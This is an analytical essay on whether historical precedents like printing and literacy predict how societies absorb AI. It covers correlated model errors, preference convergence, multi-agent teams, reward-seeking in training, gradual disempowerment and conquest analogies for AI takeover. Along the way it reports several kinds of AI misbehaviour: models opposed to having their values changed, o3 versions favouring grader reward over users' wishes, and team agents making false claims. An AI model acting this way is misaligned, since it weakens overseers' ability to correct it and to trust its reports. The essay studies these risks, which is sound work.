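People who learn separately make different mistakes, which is one reason to ask for a second opinion. If five reviewers each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are independent, all five will miss only one fault in 100,000. If five copies of one model each miss the same one fault in ten, the group will still miss one in ten.

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different these models are. They took hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, two models would pick the same wrong answer only as often as chance predicts.

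| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong answer.

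However, some agreement above chance is to be expected. People who write multiple-choice tests try to include tempting wrong answers, and two students who guess wrong will often choose the same one. Answer keys also contain errors, and on those questions good models would agree because they were right. Tempting answers and faulty keys could each account for some of the agreement, and faulty keys might help explain why better models agree more. A fairer test would compare the models with people answering the same questions. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison close to this for creative tasks, where language models' responses were much more alike than people's.

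They also simulated a job market in which twenty employers each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75^20 ≈ 0.003). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom human recruiters would also have rejected, but a good candidate whom the models underrate would have nowhere else to apply.

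Shared errors also weaken one of the main ways to supervise AI, which is to have models evaluate other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

A literate public makes shared mistakes too. Judges across central Europe relied on the same manual for hunting witches. But readers bring different experiences and loyalties to what they read, so somebody usually disagrees. Luther and the theologians in Rome studied the same Bible and came to opposite conclusions about indulgences. That variety made errors more likely to be challenged, but it also contributed to wars of religion. Copies of a model might well avoid such conflicts while all believing the same false thing.

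### What copying can't multiply

If copies think alike, a million of them may do much less work than a million different people. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* made this objection in about 2012. The commenter argued that copies with the same interests, searching the same literature, would follow up the same references and all neglect any idea that the original mind found unpromising, so "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics".

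MacAskill and Moorhouse use an exponent of 3/4, which already allows for some duplicated work, so a thousand times as many researchers do only about 178 times as much research. Nobody has measured the exponent for copies of one model. If it were 1/2, a thousand times as many copies would do only about 32 times as much research.

Companies can reduce the overlap by giving copies different tasks and instructions. This may not be enough to make them think differently, because research cited by Kim and colleagues found that changing a model's prompts and settings did little to vary the code it wrote. Still, duplication wastes effort without stopping progress. Exact copies also have an advantage that no human team has. Another commenter on the same draft pointed out that an AI could test changes to itself by running slightly different versions from the same starting state on the same problem,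 which psychologists can never do with people.

Vinding raises a different objection in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. Most of what people do at work isn't written down, from operating the controls on an oil rig to reading a colleague's face. Economists and philosophers call this tacit knowledge. A machine can't deduce it from a few principles, so in his view a system can expand the economy only by working with the people who have it.

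In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Sotala replies that tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which machines learn well if they have enough examples. When he wrote, computers could already beat people at recognising faces, and an AI system had just improved the energy efficiency of Google's data centres, which engineers had already worked hard to optimise. If AI saves money, he argues, businesses will install sensors to collect the data it needs, or reorganise the work so that the old know-how no longer matters. Amazon's warehouses already stored goods in an order that made little sense to people, and software directed the workers where to go.

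Sotala's reply is persuasive about knowledge that sensors can capture, but collecting the examples takes time and the sensors cost money. A factory with three workers who understand an old machine may never produce enough data to replace them. But because AI can be copied, an AI company has to learn to operate a common type of machine only once, and can then sell the skill to every factory that has one. Tacit knowledge is therefore a stronger barrier in jobs that vary between workplaces than in jobs that are much the same everywhere.

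Physical production is a firmer limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance less by 2030 than the digital parts. Instances also depend on factories, because they run on chips. Li and Bye base their estimate on memory because its supply limits how many chips can be made. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. So however easy the weights are to copy, the number of instances can grow only as fast as people build chips and data centres or find ways to run more instances on each chip.

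### From 30,000 to 5 billion

In *Engineering Utopia*, J. Storrs Hall doubted that a single AI would outgrow the world by improving itself in isolation. While it worked on its own software, the rest of the economy would be improving software too, so the AI would do better to specialise in what it did best and buy everything else. But AIs can exchange ideas with one another much faster than with people, and Hall suggested that a community of them might grow from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade.

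That requires growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown at about that rate since 2022. The match is partly luck, since Hall was counting human equivalents and Emberson counts computing power. Several more years of such growth would also require enormous amounts of electricity and money. Still, the most extravagant-sounding number in Hall's scenario needs no faster growth than the chip industry has recently achieved. It is more doubtful that each unit of computing power would do the work of a person across the whole economy.

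Sotala suggests that a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would usually hire another digital mind, because waiting for a person to do the same job would feel like six weeks instead of an hour. At first, AIs would gain from trading with people, as Vinding expects. As their community grew, they might come to trade mainly with each other and have little use for humans. Hall thought people could not oversee such a community in real time, because a new set of ideas might spread through it in minutes.

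Sotala acknowledges that the speed advantage applies only to mental work, and that an AI that needed something manufactured might as well order it from people. That would slow the separation for as long as people ran the factories. For now, agents also normally do business with each other on someone's behalf and with someone's money. This ownership could keep people in charge even if most transactions were between machines, provided the owners could still tell what their agents were doing. Of the three standards of smooth absorption, this scenario threatens control first. It could also stop the benefits from spreading, because people with nothing to sell to the AI economy would depend on its owners or on governments for a share.

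Copying might also improve safety, since Hanson thought it could keep the values of new minds closer to those of old ones. This is an advantage if the first mind has good values, because developers have to instill them only once, not in a million minds separately. But if the first mind has a flaw that its developers missed, every copy has it too. Whether copies would pursue the same ends when working apart is a separate question.

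### What print copied

Printing is the closest historical case to copying AI, because a press could turn out a thousand identical texts for little more than the cost of paper and labour. Like a flaw in a copied AI, a misprint reached every reader of an edition, and a correction reached every reader of the next one. But a merchant who bought Ortelius's atlas in 1570 kept its mistakes until he bought a newer edition, whereas an AI company can correct every instance on its servers at once.

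Copying an AI differs from printing a book because a book still relies on its reader's skill. The closest thing to a printed skill was probably the table of interest in a business manual. If the sum a merchant needed wasn't in the table, he had to work it out or pay someone who could. An AI instance can work it out itself. In Kremer's terms, any number of farmers could use the same plough design, but each still needed a farmer's skill to use it. With AI, people can copy the skill too, as long as they have the chips to run it.

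This difference could reverse one of printing's best effects. A book was useless without a reader, so cheaper books made learning to read more worthwhile, and the number of capable people grew along with the number of copies. AI instances can do some of the reading and calculating themselves, so as they become cheaper, people may have less reason to spend years learning skills that a company can copy in an afternoon.

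## Goal coherence: many disagreeing people against systems trained alike

Copies of an AI model have the same skills, but they wouldn't necessarily act together. Newly literate and educated people also shared skills, and they didn't act together. When German peasants printed their demands in 1525, Martin Luther, then the most widely printed author in Germany, published a tract urging the lords to kill the rebels. Readers had the same needs as everyone around them, and learning to read did not make them agree, so rulers never faced the literate as a single party. When one group of readers became too powerful, others usually had the skill and motive to oppose it.

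If AI systems acted as one party, they would have no similar check on one another, and past gains would be a poor guide to whether people would keep control.

Goal coherence is the degree to which a mind, or a group of minds, consistently pursues the same ends. A single system is coherent if it pursues the same ends however someone words a request and however long the task takes. A group of systems also has to coordinate, because members with the same aim can still get in each other's way, as drivers do when they all take the same shortcut and cause a traffic jam.

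### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. A model's choices are inconsistent if, for example, it prefers the parrot to a piano, the piano to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot, because no ranking can fit all three choices.

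To allow for some randomness, they gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and chose the numbers that best matched the model's answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap between the two averages equals the combined spread, the model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time. The closer these predictions come to the model's real choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

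Larger models were more coherent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triplets formed a circle like the one with the parrot. Their preferences also partly carried over to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, where the largest models named the option they valued most just over 60% of the time.

More capable models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies had trained them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the companies train on much of the same text. This similarity matters more for the comparison with history than the coherence of any single model does, because it suggests that buying AI from several companies might not produce the variety of aims that a literate public had.

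The main objection is that preferences measured this way depend on the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues recognise this, so they presented each pair of options to the model in both orders and combined the results. That is a sensible way to estimate an average preference, but it can hide inconsistency. A model that always picked the first option would seem indifferent between all of them. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet its answer to a direct question may be that it values people from all countries equally. It is unclear which of these answers, if either, would guide GPT-4o in real decisions.

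Coherent preferences need not be hostile, either. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which would make training mistakes harder to correct, but most of them were also strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

### Systematic and random errors

A model with consistent preferences on a questionnaire could still behave erratically during a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

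error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model consistently pursuing the wrong goal would look like the first, and a model that is a "hot mess" would look like the second.

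They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was only partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the others but much less consistent.

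On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at heading towards it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

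This is good evidence that long tasks make today's models less consistent, but "incoherence" here measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. Suppose a small model has a total error of 100, half from variance and half systematic, and a larger model has a total error of 10, with 80% from variance. The larger model is more incoherent by this measure but more reliable, because its error from variance is 8 instead of 50 and its systematic error is 2 instead of 50.

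The tasks also had right answers, which the models' training had presumably rewarded. Hägele and colleagues point out that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable, because better models would pursue the wrong objective more accurately. The experiments don't cover this case, which many people who worry about misaligned AI have in mind. The models are also from 2025 and far less capable than those available now.

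Random errors matter less when many copies pool their answers. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several runs of one model and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same. Suppose one copy's error has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 96, so that 96% of it is random. If 100 copies average their answers, variance falls to 0.96, and more than 80% of the remaining error is systematic. So copies whose individual errors seem mostly random could still have a consistent influence on anything that adds up their decisions, such as a market price or a hiring rate. Averaging doesn't help them carry out a long plan, because an agent usually can't average away a mistake it has already made in the real world.

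### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of copies of one model did not behave much like a single agent, which suggests that similar preferences don't automatically make copies work as one. A single agent, or a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model, had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each to meet the first goal. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445 a patient.

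Teams usually chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. So nobody could have predicted how a team would behave from how the model behaved alone or from how a team behaved on the other task.

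Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the estimated gap across all models from 24 points to 4. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation fits the news task less well.

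Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found problems of a different kind when agents worked for different people. They compared a single agent serving every user with a team that had a separate agent for each user. The agents in a team had to share resources such as a calendar or a budget, and the teams did worse than the single agent in every setting. In a personal assistant task, the single agent fulfilled a particular kind of request about twice as often. The agents in teams stalled, undid each other's actions and made false claims. Letting them communicate helped but didn't close the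 gap.

Agents can also fail to coordinate because they are too similar. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, even when the job requires them to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. When each agent in a group received a different number in its instructions, the average rose to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.1. Overall, agents chose the most popular option about three-quarters of the time whether their numbers were different or the same, but agents with different numbers divided up better within each group.

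These experiments make a spontaneous conspiracy among today's agents seem less likely, since teams that overlook a fault in their own program would probably struggle to organise one. But a lower risk of conspiracy would not have protected the patients whose sepsis the program missed. The teams' failures are also expensive, so companies have good reason to fix them. The remedies that worked, a single coordinator or one agent with authority over the rest, make a group of agents act more like one agent. Companies might therefore make AI systems more coherent just by trying to make them useful.

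### Strategies that work everywhere

Systems could also behave alike because training favours the same strategies in each. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks, grade the attempts and adjust the model so that highly graded behaviour becomes more common. This can spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a model infers the grading criteria in 10% of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. If each round of training reinforces behaviours in proportion to their success rates, the share of such attempts rises to about 14% after one round and 87% after ten.

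Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to describe this kind of change. It splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to the trait's association with success and a part due to changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to features inside a language model during 20 rounds of training on maths problems. The training rewarded only correct answers, but the equation closely predicted how the internal features changed.

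Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework for measuring why some traits become more common in training. It predicts that, for the same total amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. In the example above, working out what the grader wants helps with every task. A habit that gave the same advantage in only one kind of task out of a hundred would grow from 10% to just 10.5% in ten rounds. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at the start, but if it starts ten times rarer, training must be ten times as varied.

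Evidence from real models is limited. Apollo Research and OpenAI told versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader would reward one thing while another authority, such as their users, wanted something else. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. The project was small, and Olmo 3 had probably been through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so this is only weak evidence against the original result, but it does suggest that such training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

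Even if every model learned to seek reward, they wouldn't necessarily cooperate. Two shopkeepers who both want to be the richest person in town are rivals because they share that ambition. Similarly, a model that tries to earn high grades for itself gains nothing from another model's high grades unless the same process grades them both. Shared preferences about the state of the world, such as whether AIs should own property, would be a better basis for joint action, because every system that had them could work towards the same result. The convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found is therefore more worrying in this respect than reward-seeking, though it is weaker evidence about behaviour.

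### Institutions for AI agents

Evans and colleagues, who see AI as the latest in a series of social "intelligence explosions", expect billions or trillions of agents with different perspectives. They think developers rely too much on correcting each model individually, the way a parent corrects a child, and that this can't scale to so many agents. Human societies work without everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because people know what a judge, a lawyer and a juror are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues therefore want digital courts and markets, an approach they call institutional alignment. They regard conflict between agents as a resource.

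The experiments with teams give this idea some support. A safety lead running on the same model as its teammates made the team's decisions much safer, so a role can change what a group does without any change to the model. But ordinary peer review, one of the most familiar human institutions, did not work reliably. No agent in the teams was trying to cause harm, so the experiments don't show whether a safety lead could stop one that was.

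The agents would also vary less than one might expect from their number. Billions of them may run on a few dozen models, and different models often make the same mistakes. If the judge, lawyers and jurors in a trial were all copies of one model, the trial could follow every rule of procedure and still give the defendant no protection from that model's blind spots. Evans and colleagues propose AI auditors with opposing interests. These would help if their values differed in practice, but the convergence of models' preferences gives some reason to doubt that they would.

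Human institutions also depend on penalties. A judge who takes bribes risks prison and disgrace, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for an agent that can copy itself. Companies and officials could still face penalties for what their agents do, which is a good reason to keep a human or a company legally responsible for each agent.

Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, is sceptical for another reason. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent, and he cites the diminishing returns to scientific research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now roughly balance, in which case societies of agents trained on human knowledge would get stuck where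 people are stuck. He gives no evidence that they do balance, and the possibility looks less likely after a year in which AI helped to settle famous mathematical problems.

Holme's other, stronger objection is that people should stop basing arguments on analogies with human society, though he admits to having just made one himself. AI agents currently resemble people because they learned from human text, but commercial pressure could soon shape them into something different. If so, we could learn little from the history of courts and markets about how to govern them. The same concern applies to using the history of literacy or schooling to predict how societies will absorb AI.

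### Firms, states and the people inside them

People already live with powerful collective agents. Evans and colleagues note that a company or a state has a legal identity and acts in ways that no individual member fully controls. Farrell and Shalizi are more cautious in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that markets and bureaucracies lack anything one could reasonably call intentions, though people have long treated them as if they were intelligent agents, kind or hostile. Either way, a system can do harm without intentions, as when a person loses their home because of a rule that nobody meant to apply to a case like theirs.

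Firms and states are coherent enough to build railways and fight wars, but not very coherent. Departments compete for budgets, and governments subsidise things they also tax. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Entities the first group considered more intelligent seemed less coherent to the second. The survey measures only people's impressions, but its result fits the common experience that large organisations often work against themselves.

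Organisations also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. In late October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a final battle against the British navy. The mutiny spread to other ports and then to cities, and the Kaiser abdicated less than two weeks after it began. Many of the sailors had attended schools meant to teach them obedience.

Refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Officials in Mao's China took grain from starving villages, and magistrates across Europe had people executed for witchcraft. But rulers and employers have to consider that people might refuse, even when no one does. A government has to keep enough soldiers, clerks and taxpayers willing to cooperate, and each of them decides separately.

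If AI agents did these jobs, their developers could train them to refuse illegal or cruel orders too, which might even work better than relying on frightened conscripts. But thousands of copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, and whoever controlled their training would have a large influence on which. The 1918 mutiny began with a few crews and grew as others joined them, while an army of identical agents might have no small group that would refuse first.

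### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could end this dependence on people without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. As AI becomes able to do more of this at lower cost, companies and governments replace people with it. Those that don't will fall behind their competitors.
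3. The less these institutions need people, the less reason they have to serve them, and the less people can achieve by striking, protesting or refusing to fight.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. A company with hardly any employees may lobby for laws that suit automated companies, and a government that collects little tax from wages has less reason to resist.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar scenario from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate themselves to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies, because people slow things down. Eventually the automated industries can sustain an economy without humans. This resembles Sotala's suggestion that fast digital minds would hire each other.

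Incoherence among AI systems offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, which requires only that each company or government finds it convenient to replace some people with AI. The pressure to automate would be just as strong if the systems had conflicting goals, made random mistakes and belonged to rivals, and rivalry could even strengthen it. Incoherence would be more of an obstacle to joint action against people, because many systems would have to share an aim and coordinate for long enough to carry it out. Evidence from long tasks and from teams suggests that today's models would do this badly. Incoherent systems can still cause accidents, or do great harm if someone instructs them to.

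*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a good objection to versions like the one Atoosa Kasirzadeh has suggested, in which AI undermines economies and political systems until they collapse. AI development relies on chip factories, power grids and investors, so a society in serious decline might be unable to continue it. The objection is weaker against the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, because there the economy could keep growing while less and less of it served people.

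People might also keep more influence than their share of the work suggests. Air traffic controllers are a tiny part of the workforce, but a country can't run its airports without them. If AI did 95% of the work in an economy and people did the 5% that AI couldn't, a general strike would still stop almost everything. The same bottlenecks that limit how much AI can speed up research would protect people's bargaining power. But only the people doing the remaining jobs would have this protection, and they would lose it as AI learned to do those jobs.

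Law offers longer-lasting protection. Retired people in many countries do little paid work, yet they receive pensions and vote in large numbers. But they also have working children and grandchildren who expect to grow old, so their case shows only that a society can look after some people it doesn't need for work. Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and its government has since depended less than most on taxing its people's work. It remained democratic and saved much of the oil money for the public. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived, though, and many countries without them have used oil revenue to pay for repression. If Norway is a fair guide, governments would have to secure people's votes and their share of the income before AI replaced most of their work, while people could still refuse to work.

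## Rival reference classes and how to combine them

In the historical cases, the people who became more capable were largely the people who had to adapt. Printed interest tables threatened a merchant's business by helping his competitors, but he could keep up by learning to read them too. Because the new abilities were their own, people could also refuse to work or fight.

History also includes many cases in which one group became more capable and another had to live with the consequences. If AI systems come to act for themselves, or for a few owners, those cases are a closer comparison, and many of them went very badly.

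### When someone else holds the capability

The arrival of humans was a case of this kind for most large animals. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites estimates that about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths) died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, shortly after people reached them. The losses were 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside early humans for much longer.

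The climate was also changing as the last ice age ended, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss people caused. The case that people were responsible is stronger in New Zealand, where they arrived around 1300 and the moa, a giant flightless bird, disappeared within about two centuries.

The estimate of risk from this class depends on which species belong in it. If humans are the only member, the estimate is 50%, because half of the megafauna species died out. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is 50%/8, or about 6%. Averaging over the roughly 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice.

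Animals also had no say in what humans were like, whereas people design and train AI systems. Humans killed megafauna mostly by hunting them, which is an unlikely way for AI to do harm. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting was one form of a more general problem, a species using its surroundings without regard to its neighbours. That is plausible, but it makes the comparison an analogy about indifference, while the 50% figure comes from hunting and habitat change.

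Human conquests avoid some of these problems because both sides were people. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, used the Spanish conquests in the Americas to argue that an AI would not need an overwhelming advantage to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Both forces had better weapons than their opponents but were not vastly more intelligent or better organised.

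Historians such as Matthew Restall object that this version leaves out most of the people who fought. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined the siege of the capital. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed many of its defenders. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between two brothers over the Inca throne, and Inca rulers held out in the mountains for another forty years.

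The objection about disease weakens the analogy considerably, since the Spaniards' immunity was an accidental advantage that they did not understand. Kokotajlo's third example shows how much this immunity may have mattered. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515 without the help of an epidemic, but the Portuguese did not go on to conquer India.

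The objection about allies is less reassuring. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone and probably thought they were using the Spaniards. An AI system, or a company that controlled one, could also look for people who would gain from helping it.

These examples show that a small group can take over a much larger society, but we can learn little from them about how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo chose famous victories. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived.

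### Whether people gain what AI gains

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a better AI makes its users more capable in much the same way as a better book does. They think it is a mistake to treat AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, AI belongs in the same reference class as literacy and schooling.

They accept that this fails in a few areas where speed matters. In chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever move it suggests. Nuclear reactors also need reactions faster than a person's, but engineers automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. Elsewhere they expect trained people to match AI, partly because some things are too random for anyone to predict well. They base their prediction about geopolitical forecasting on this argument, and they are most confident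 in that prediction for teams of people.

Forecasting tournaments now offer a fairly direct test. In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot Metaculus ran on a Google model came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Cup in August 2026.

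Winning a contest with hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill, so one victory is limited evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a better comparison, in which a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters competed against a team of the top bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Period | Bot team's score per question |
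|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time. Some individual people are still ahead. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

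The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. This is a fair criticism of that benchmark, although Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells human superforecasters' predictions. The criticism doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, where the professionals competed each season.

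Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has barely held up. They expected AI to do no better than trained teams because those teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If so, the bots should now stop improving relative to people. If the limit is higher, they should pull clearly ahead within a year or two. A tie in 2026 fits both possibilities, but the gap shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, so I doubt that the bots will stop exactly at the human level.

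Their broader reply depends on what people can do with AI, which requires a different test that compares forecasters who use an AI with the same AI on its own. If the forecasters do better, they are adding to the AI's work and can catch some of its mistakes. If they do best by accepting every answer, as in chess, they still benefit from the AI's skill, but only as long as it does what they want. A chess player can safely trust a program because it has no goals outside the game.

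In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters may not yet be good at conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. Whether societies would cope with superhuman AI if it arrived is also a conditional question, so a good record in the Metaculus Cup doesn't yet make AI forecasters a reliable guide to it.

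### Growth eras and earlier technologies

Robin Hanson's class of growth eras gives a forecast about speed. In his reply to Chalmers, he used rounder figures than in his earlier work:

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 100,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 100 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |
| Next era, if the jump is similar | 8 to 12 weeks | 67 to 100 times |

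An economy that doubled every ten weeks would grow about 37-fold in a year. Hanson also estimated that such an era should begin within about a century if eras last for similar numbers of doublings. The forager population grew from about ten thousand to ten million, which is ten doublings. He thought the industrial economy had already doubled more times than the forager or farming population did.

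The forecast rests on very few jumps and changes a lot depending on the figures used. Hanson's earlier estimates implied a doubling time of one or two weeks. He also measures population in the first two eras and economic output in the third, so the speed-up from farming to industry compares population growth with economic growth. The class is still useful as a warning that growth rates have changed enormously before. The argument from past gains tends to leave this out because it covers only the last five centuries.

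The evidence from growth eras is mixed on whether the next change would go smoothly. People who joined a new era generally gained power, though early farmers often ate worse than foragers. People outside it often lost their land. Farmers from what is now Turkey began to spread across Europe more than 8,000 years ago and largely replaced the hunter-gatherers there. In the nineteenth century, industrial countries colonised most of Africa and much of Asia. A forecaster who uses this class therefore still has to judge whether people would be inside or outside the next era.

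Earlier technologies are a more hopeful reference class. Besides the slow spread of electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor point to cases in which markets and regulators penalized carelessness. Waymo expanded its self-driving taxi service cautiously and became the leader in the field. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence after poor safety results, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too fast.

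In each of these cases, people had a chance to learn from a failure. A regulator can take away a taxi company's licence because the company's cars can't prevent it. If AI systems, or whoever controlled them, became powerful enough to ignore regulators, this process would fail. This reference class is therefore good evidence about how quickly benefits might spread and how people deal with ordinary accidents, but weak evidence about control.

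### Freitas-Groff's six classes

Freitas-Groff's 2023 exercise is the fullest attempt to make numerical estimates from classes like these. He estimated how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction and what share of the resources now available to people it might come to control. The table gives his averages for the first fifty years after such an AI appears.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
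|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | |
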